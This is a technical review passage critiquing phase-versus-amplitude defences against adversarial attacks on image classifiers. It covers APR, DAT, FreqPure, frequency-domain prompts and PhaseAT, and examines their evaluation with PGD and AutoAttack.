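Learning to classify by phase does not make a network robust to attacks. APR encourages a network to rely on phase more strongly than the other methods do, but it gives almost no protection against PGD. The ResNet-50 networks trained on phase-only images or on images with randomly exchanged amplitudes were not robust to PGD either.

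Training on either kind of swapped image protects a classifier about equally well. When training used FGSM, the adversarial-phase images did better on all three networks. When it used PGD, the adversarial-amplitude images did better on two of the three. Tan and colleagues also trained WideResNet on each kind of altered image without any clean ones. Accuracy under PGD was 40.4% with adversarial-amplitude images and 40.8% with adversarial-phase images. If relying on phase were what protected the classifier, the adversarial-amplitude images should have done clearly better.

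The swapped images beat complete adversarial examples in only one case, ResNet-18 trained with FGSM. Both kinds of swap prevented the catastrophic overfitting that occurred with ordinary adversarial training, in which the network learned to recognise FGSM's particular perturbations but failed against PGD.

A likely reason is that swapped images are perturbed less. When perturbations are small, each swap keeps about half of the attack's energy, so a change of 8/255 at every pixel becomes a typical change of about 5.7/255. The swap also disrupts FGSM's pattern of changing every pixel by the full budget. Tan and colleagues likewise describe the perturbations in adversarial-amplitude images as "moderate".

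Another of their experiments suggests that many changes to the images would have a similar effect. A WideResNet trained only on FGSM examples was 19.1% accurate under PGD. Applying APR to the images before attacking them raised this to 36.4%, close to the roughly 40% from the two swaps. On CIFAR-100, APR and the two swaps raised accuracy from 0.7% to between 14.3% and 16.8%.

Milder training images would also explain the trade-off in the PGD rows. Training ResNet-18 with adversarial-amplitude images instead of complete adversarial examples raised its accuracy on clean images from 85.0% to 90.1%, but lowered its accuracy under PGD by six points. Researchers could test this explanation by training a network on complete adversarial examples with perturbations scaled down to the energy of those in the adversarial-amplitude images.

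Relying on phase does seem to help against common corruptions. At the highest severity, the ResNet-18 trained with FGSM and adversarial-amplitude images was 84.9% accurate, compared with 82.9% for adversarial-phase images and 80.9% for clean images alone. APR did best, at 85.9%.

The two swaps also give different results when the training attack is very large. With a budget of half the pixel range, the perturbation can be about as strong as the picture. A WideResNet trained on the adversarial-amplitude images from this attack was 93.7% accurate on clean images and 15.5% accurate under an $\ell_2$ version of PGD. When trained on the adversarial-phase images, it was 89.9% accurate on clean images and 0.9% accurate under the same PGD attack. An image that keeps its original phase still shows its object after such a large attack, so the network can learn from it.

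### A step larger than the budget

Tan and colleagues state that their test attack used 20 steps of size 0.1 within a budget of 8/255, which is about 0.031. If 0.1 is a change in pixel value, one step is more than three times the budget and larger than the whole allowed range, which runs from −8/255 to +8/255. Wherever a pixel starts, a single step takes it past the limit, and the projection brings it back to the edge. Unless a pixel reaches black or white first, the attack becomes

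$$x_{k+1} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_k)\big),$$

which is FGSM repeated 20 times, with each gradient taken at the previous result. It can only try perturbations that change every pixel by the full budget. Suppose the loss is highest when a certain pixel rises by 3/255. The attack overshoots to +8/255, finds that the gradient now points down, jumps to −8/255, and never settles in between.

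Such an attack would be weaker than PGD with small steps, and the accuracies in the table would be too high. The stated step size could also be a fraction of the budget, since attack libraries define the step differently. In that case each step is 0.8/255, and 20 steps are enough to cross the allowed range. The paper is also inconsistent about the step size used in training, which is 0.1 in the text and 2/255 in the caption of the results table.

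The attack reduced every normally trained network to 0.2% accuracy or less, but the results give another reason to doubt that it was strong enough. After PGD training on complete adversarial examples, ResNet-18 was 59.9% accurate under FGSM and 53.9% under PGD, a gap of six points. After training on adversarial-amplitude images, the figures were 72.8% and 47.9%, and after training on adversarial-phase images, they were 69.4% and 44.0%. These gaps of about 25 points mean that the loss curves sharply near the images, so one gradient is a poor guide to the best perturbation, and even twenty steps may be too few to find it. Tan and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which would have been a better check.

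### How DAT works

The most developed attempt to build robustness on phase is DAT, short for dual adversarial training. Blending each training image's amplitude with that of a random image had already improved accuracy on adversarial examples in Li and colleagues' swap tests. They saw a problem with random images, though. If the two images are too different, the blend disrupts the patterns that phase carries, and if they are too similar, the network can go on using amplitude. DAT therefore learns which amplitudes to blend in. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, it does the following:

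1. A small generator network takes 100 random numbers and the classifier's current scores for $x$, and produces an amplitude spectrum $A_G$.
2. DAT blends $A_G$ with the image's own amplitude, giving $A_G$ a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and keeps the image's own phase. The result is the blended image $\hat{x}$.
3. It attacks both images, with five gradient steps each, to get the adversarial examples $x'$ and $\hat{x}'$.
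4. It updates the classifier to lower a loss that depends on all four images, and updates the generator to raise the same loss.

The loss for one image and its adversarial example is

$$L_{\text{AT}}(x) = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'), f(x)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the classifier's output. The cross-entropy CE is large when the correct label gets a low probability, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is large when the classifier gives different answers for the image and its adversarial example. The full loss adds the blended image and a third term:

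$$L_{\text{DAT}} = \tfrac12\big[L_{\text{AT}}(x) + L_{\text{AT}}(\hat{x})\big] + \omega\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x), f(\hat{x})\big).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is a symmetric measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It penalises the classifier for changing its prediction when only the amplitude has changed. Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 15 and $\omega$ to 2.

The generator ends in a sigmoid, so its outputs lie between 0 and 1. In a 32 × 32 image with typical contrast, the amplitudes average about 8, and $X(0,0)$ is about 512. Unless the code rescales one of the two spectra, blending them would mostly darken the image and lower its contrast by a random factor. The method would then be closer to ordinary brightness and contrast augmentation than its description suggests.

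The blended images in DAT help only when the network can process them partly separately from the other images. DAT does this through batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the values inside each layer to a common mean and spread, then multiplies and shifts them by learned amounts. It uses one set of learned amounts for original images and their adversarial examples, and another for the blended images. With a single shared set, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 51.4% to 46.5%, three points below the same training without blended images.

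### The theorem about amplitude features

Li and colleagues also offer a theorem that minimising the training loss drives the classifier's weights on amplitude features to zero. The theorem assumes that each feature in the network's last layer comes from either amplitude or phase, and that the altered training images change the amplitude features more than the phase features.

The proof expands the loss around the average features of an image and its altered copies. If the features vary independently, the second-order part of the expansion is bounded by a multiple of

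$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{j,i}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is a feature and $w_{j,i}$ is its weight in the score for class $j$. A large weight on a feature that varies a lot is expensive, so training should reduce it.

This supports a smaller weight, but not a weight of zero. Take a score $w_a h_a + w_p h_p$ that should equal 1, where both features average 1 and vary independently, the amplitude feature with variance 1 and the phase feature with variance 0.1. The expected squared error is

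$$(1 - w_a - w_p)^2 + w_a^2 + 0.1\,w_p^2,$$

and it is smallest at $w_a = 0.08$ and $w_p = 0.83$. The amplitude feature keeps a tenth of the phase feature's weight, because it still carries some information. The proof gets zero by setting aside the first part of the loss, on the ground that a trained network has little left to gain there.

The assumption is also less well supported than it looks. Li and colleagues justify it by saying that DAT perturbs only the amplitude spectrum, but the altered copies in the theorem include adversarial examples, which they themselves say damage phase more than amplitude. The blending may well change the images more than the adversarial perturbation does, though. The theorem also assumes that a deep network has separate phase and amplitude features, and whether this is true is a harder question.

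### What DAT gains and why

The first table compares DAT with earlier adversarial training methods. PGD-AT is the method of Mądry and colleagues, TRADES trains networks to balance clean and robust accuracy, and Squeeze Training was one of the strongest methods in the comparison. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked at 8/255, and the figures are averages over seven runs.

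| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.78 | 51.30 | 47.63 |
| TRADES | 82.41 | 52.76 | 49.37 |
| Squeeze Training | 83.10 | 54.53 | 50.51 |
| DAT | 84.17 | 57.55 | 51.36 |

DAT leads Squeeze Training by 3.0 points under PGD but by only 0.9 under AutoAttack. The smaller lead is still several times the variation between runs, so it is probably real. But about two thirds of the lead under PGD comes from images on which PGD failed and AutoAttack succeeded. DAT changes only the training, so the finished classifier has no purifier or random step that could hinder an attack. AutoAttack is therefore a reasonable test of DAT, and a specially designed attack is less necessary than for defences that change the image before classification.

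The next table compares DAT with other ways of altering the training images. CutOut blanks out a square of the image, CutMix pastes in a patch from another image, and AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of ordinary edits. Li and colleagues combined each of these with DAT's attack and training strategy. The first row gives a range because they ran the baseline twice.

| Change to training images | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
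|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8–53.1 | 49.5–49.6 |
| Amplitude blended with a random image's | 55.3 | 49.8 |
| CutMix | 55.8 | 50.1 |
| CutOut | 55.9 | 50.3 |
| AutoAugment | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Generator's amplitude, without blending | 55.6 | 50.1 |
| Full DAT | 57.6 | 51.4 |

Blending in random amplitudes raised accuracy by about 2.6 points under PGD but only 0.3 under AutoAttack, a gain within the variation between runs. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have seemed to support the view that relying on phase makes a classifier robust. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 0.4 points under PGD and 0.9 under AutoAttack, so PGD does not always exaggerate the benefit.

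The three ordinary augmentations did at least as well as random blending on both datasets, although none of them is designed to make the network use phase. Blanking out a square, for instance, changes the phase spectrum. Greater variety in the training images is therefore enough to explain the gain from random blending.

The generator's gains are harder to attribute to something other than phase. It added another 1.6 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100, and adding it to PGD-AT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.6% to 51.0%. But the generator also learns to produce whatever amplitudes the classifier currently handles worst, and harder training images might help regardless of which component was changed. A second generator that learned to disturb phase and left amplitude alone would be a suitable control. If it helped as much, the benefit would come from the search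 for difficult images rather than from phase.

Results from the generator without blending support the same conclusion. This generator discards the original amplitudes, so it should push the network towards phase more than full DAT does, but the network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.2 points lower than with full DAT. Li and colleagues conclude that the network still needs some of the original amplitude information. Of the upper limits on $\lambda$ they tried, 0.8 gave the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 gave the best on CIFAR-100.

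All these gains are small compared with those from larger networks and more data. Replacing ResNet-18 with WideResNet-34-10 raised DAT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.4% to 56.5%. It reached 68.2% with WideResNet-28-10, two further training techniques and 20 million extra training images from a diffusion model. IKL-AT, a competing method that does not separate phase from amplitude, reached 67.8% with the same network and number of generated images. Each of the last two figures comes from a single run, so the 0.4-point difference is weak evidence that DAT is better.

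### FreqPure

Unlike DAT, which changes the training, FreqPure changes the image before classification. Ordinary diffusion purification adds noise that damages the picture as well as the perturbation, and Pei and colleagues designed FreqPure to avoid this problem. They had measured that attacks do less damage at low frequencies, so they wanted the purifier to preserve the input's low frequencies.

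At each step of removing that noise, the diffusion model estimates what the finished clean image will look like. FreqPure corrects that estimate before the next step:

- It replaces the estimate's low-frequency amplitudes with the input's.
- It allows the estimate's low-frequency phases to differ from the input's by at most a fixed angle.
- It leaves the high frequencies to the diffusion model.

Pei and colleagues treat amplitude and phase differently because they believe that attacks change low-frequency phase but not low-frequency amplitude, although their measurements do not establish this.

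The results are difficult to judge because there are two very different sets for the same test, with WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. According to a notice at the top of the paper, the experimental results have been updated. One set gives 88.3% accuracy under PGD and 90.4% under AutoAttack, and the other gives 59.4% and 77.4%. Earlier diffusion purifiers in the same comparison scored between 49% and 57% under PGD, so the lower set is an ordinary improvement, while the higher one would be a gain of more than 30 points. Until someone else repeats the test, the lower set is safer to use.

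Pei and colleagues adapted their attacks to the purifier. Because the purifier adds random noise, they averaged the gradient over 20 runs. They also needed the gradient of the whole denoising process, which takes a great deal of computation, so they used a faster approximation of that process. An approximate gradient can point in the wrong direction, and a defence can then look robust only because the attack is weak. They acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers could compute these gradients both quickly and accurately, which makes such defences hard to evaluate.

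The order of the scores suggests that this is a real problem. AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger test, and it does give lower accuracy than PGD for the adversarially trained networks in the comparison. But it gives higher accuracy than PGD for FreqPure, in both sets of results, and for every other purifier with both scores. An earlier purifier scored 49.2% under PGD and 77.1% under AutoAttack. Part of the reason may be that PGD ran for 200 steps in these tests and AutoAttack for 100. Whatever the cause, AutoAttack's accuracy figures for purifiers are too high, and PGD's may be too.

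The phase correction also added little robustness beyond the amplitude correction. In the higher set, purification with neither correction was 53.5% accurate under PGD. Copying the low-frequency amplitudes alone raised this to 87.1%, limiting the phases alone raised it to 80.5%, and doing both raised it to 88.3%. In the lower set, copying the amplitudes alone matched the full method's 77.4%. The phase correction raised accuracy on clean images from 90.8% to 94.5% in the higher set, so it seems to preserve image content more than it removes the attack.

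Copying amplitudes from the input also gives an attacker a way past the purifier. The purifier restores any change to the low-frequency amplitudes at every step, however much noise it adds. An attack restricted to those amplitudes would test this. When networks were trained on low-pass images, PGD perturbations similarly shifted into the frequency band that the networks used.

### Prompts for phase and amplitude

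Xu and colleagues' defence adds its prompts to the spectrum of each test image. If the network first predicts class $c$, the defence classifies

$$x^p = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(\big[A(x) + w\,p^{A}_{c}\big]\,e^{i(\varphi(x) + p^{\varphi}_{c})}\right),$$

where $p^{A}_{c}$ and $p^{\varphi}_{c}$ are the amplitude and phase prompts for that class and $w$ is the learned weight. Each prompt starts as the spectrum of a randomly chosen image from its class. Training then adjusts the prompts so that the network labels both clean and adversarial images correctly and the altered picture stays close to the clean one.

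An ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 94.8% accurate on clean images and 0.0% accurate under AutoAttack. With prompts that separate phase from amplitude, it was 87.1% and 37.3% accurate. Two earlier prompting methods that do not separate them stayed below 1% under AutoAttack, and an adversarially trained network without prompts reached 44.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, an ordinary network with the prompts reached only 5.3%, compared with 18.3% for adversarial training.

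These figures are for what Xu and colleagues call general attacks rather than adaptive ones, so the attacker probably computed the perturbations against the network without its prompts. The scores under C&W fit this reading. With the prompts, the ordinary network was 80.3% accurate under C&W, more than twice its accuracy under AutoAttack. C&W keeps its perturbation as small as it can, which leaves the image so close to the boundary that almost any later change can push it back to the correct side.

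The defence chooses its prompts according to the network's first prediction, which raises a further doubt about the role of phase. If the attack fooled the bare network on every image, every attacked image got the prompts of a wrong class. A cat misclassified as a truck, for example, would have received the phase prompt for trucks, so the correct label that followed could not have come from restoring the cat's phase.

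They more likely came from a part of the training that Xu and colleagues added for such mismatches. It gives an adversarial image the prompts of a random wrong class and trains those prompts so that the correct label scores highest. The prompts then work as learned counter-perturbations. The better results for phase prompts on the ordinary network suggest that phase may be a convenient place to put them, but countering a perturbation through phase is different from recovering information that the attack had removed from it.

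Xu and colleagues state that they also ran adaptive attacks and that their defence outperformed earlier methods overall. An adaptive attacker would compute the gradient through the prompts, including the choice of class. The prompts switch abruptly when the chosen class changes, which can hide the gradient. A convincing test would therefore also run the attack with the prompts fixed to each possible class in turn.

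### PhaseAT and unseen hospitals

Unlike the other defences, *PhaseAT* is meant to help medical classifiers work on images from new hospitals, where they often fail because scanners, stains and procedures differ. It trains a network against adversarial changes of phase so that the network depends less on how images from any one source look. It is unrelated to an earlier method of the same name from 2023.

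The method shifts phase only in the image's brightness channel, which contains most of the fine detail and edges. The network trains on clean images for the first five epochs. The permitted phase shift then grows steadily until epoch 25 and stays at its maximum for the last five epochs. Clean and phase-perturbed images have equal weight in the loss.

*PhaseAT* reports large gains when all the training images come from one source. In a test on tissue images from five hospitals, a DenseNet trained on one hospital's images averaged 52.1% on the other four with ordinary training and 74.3% with PhaseAT. The best competing method averaged 72.1%, so most of the gain was not unique to PhaseAT. With another hospital as the source, PhaseAT averaged 58.6% and a competitor that varies image intensity averaged 58.7%. On retinal photographs, a classifier trained on one dataset averaged 37.0% on three others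 with ordinary training and 45.0% with PhaseAT.

The evaluation measures accuracy on unaltered images from unseen hospitals and datasets. It supports phase training as a way to handle a change of source, but does not test whether phase makes a classifier robust to adversarial perturbations. A network can improve on one without improving on the other, as APR did on common corruptions.

DAT changes amplitude and keeps phase, and its developers claim that this makes the network use phase. PhaseAT does the reverse, yet its developers also claim that it makes the network rely less on appearance, which they associate with amplitude. By the reasoning that Tan and colleagues apply to adversarial-phase images, PhaseAT should instead teach a network that amplitude is the reliable component.

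Both claims could be true if the size of the change matters. Replacing a large part of the amplitude makes it useless for classification, so the network has to rely on something else. A small phase shift leaves phase useful and only penalises a network whose prediction changes too easily. DAT would then reduce reliance on amplitude, while PhaseAT would reduce sensitivity to phase. But PhaseAT's results may have another explanation, since many kinds of difficult training images can improve performance on images from a new source.

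### Measuring reliance as well as accuracy

These studies mostly report a defended classifier's accuracy and infer from the design of the defence that the classifier uses phase. The main exception is Li and colleagues' swap test, in which blending amplitudes during training improved accuracy on adversarial-phase images but hardly changed it on adversarial-amplitude images. This is the best evidence that such training affects how a network handles phase. However, the result is for random blending, whose benefit on CIFAR-10 nearly disappeared under AutoAttack, and the two kinds of swapped images may have contained different amounts of the perturbation.

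A more direct check would be to test the trained classifiers on fused images and count how often they predict the class of the image that supplied the phase. Comparing DAT with CutOut and AutoAugment would show whether DAT makes a network rely on phase more than ordinary augmentation does. If it does, researchers could vary the strength of the blending and see whether accuracy under AutoAttack rises with reliance on phase. Accuracy drops when DAT discards the original amplitudes, which suggests that relying more on phase stops helping beyond some point.
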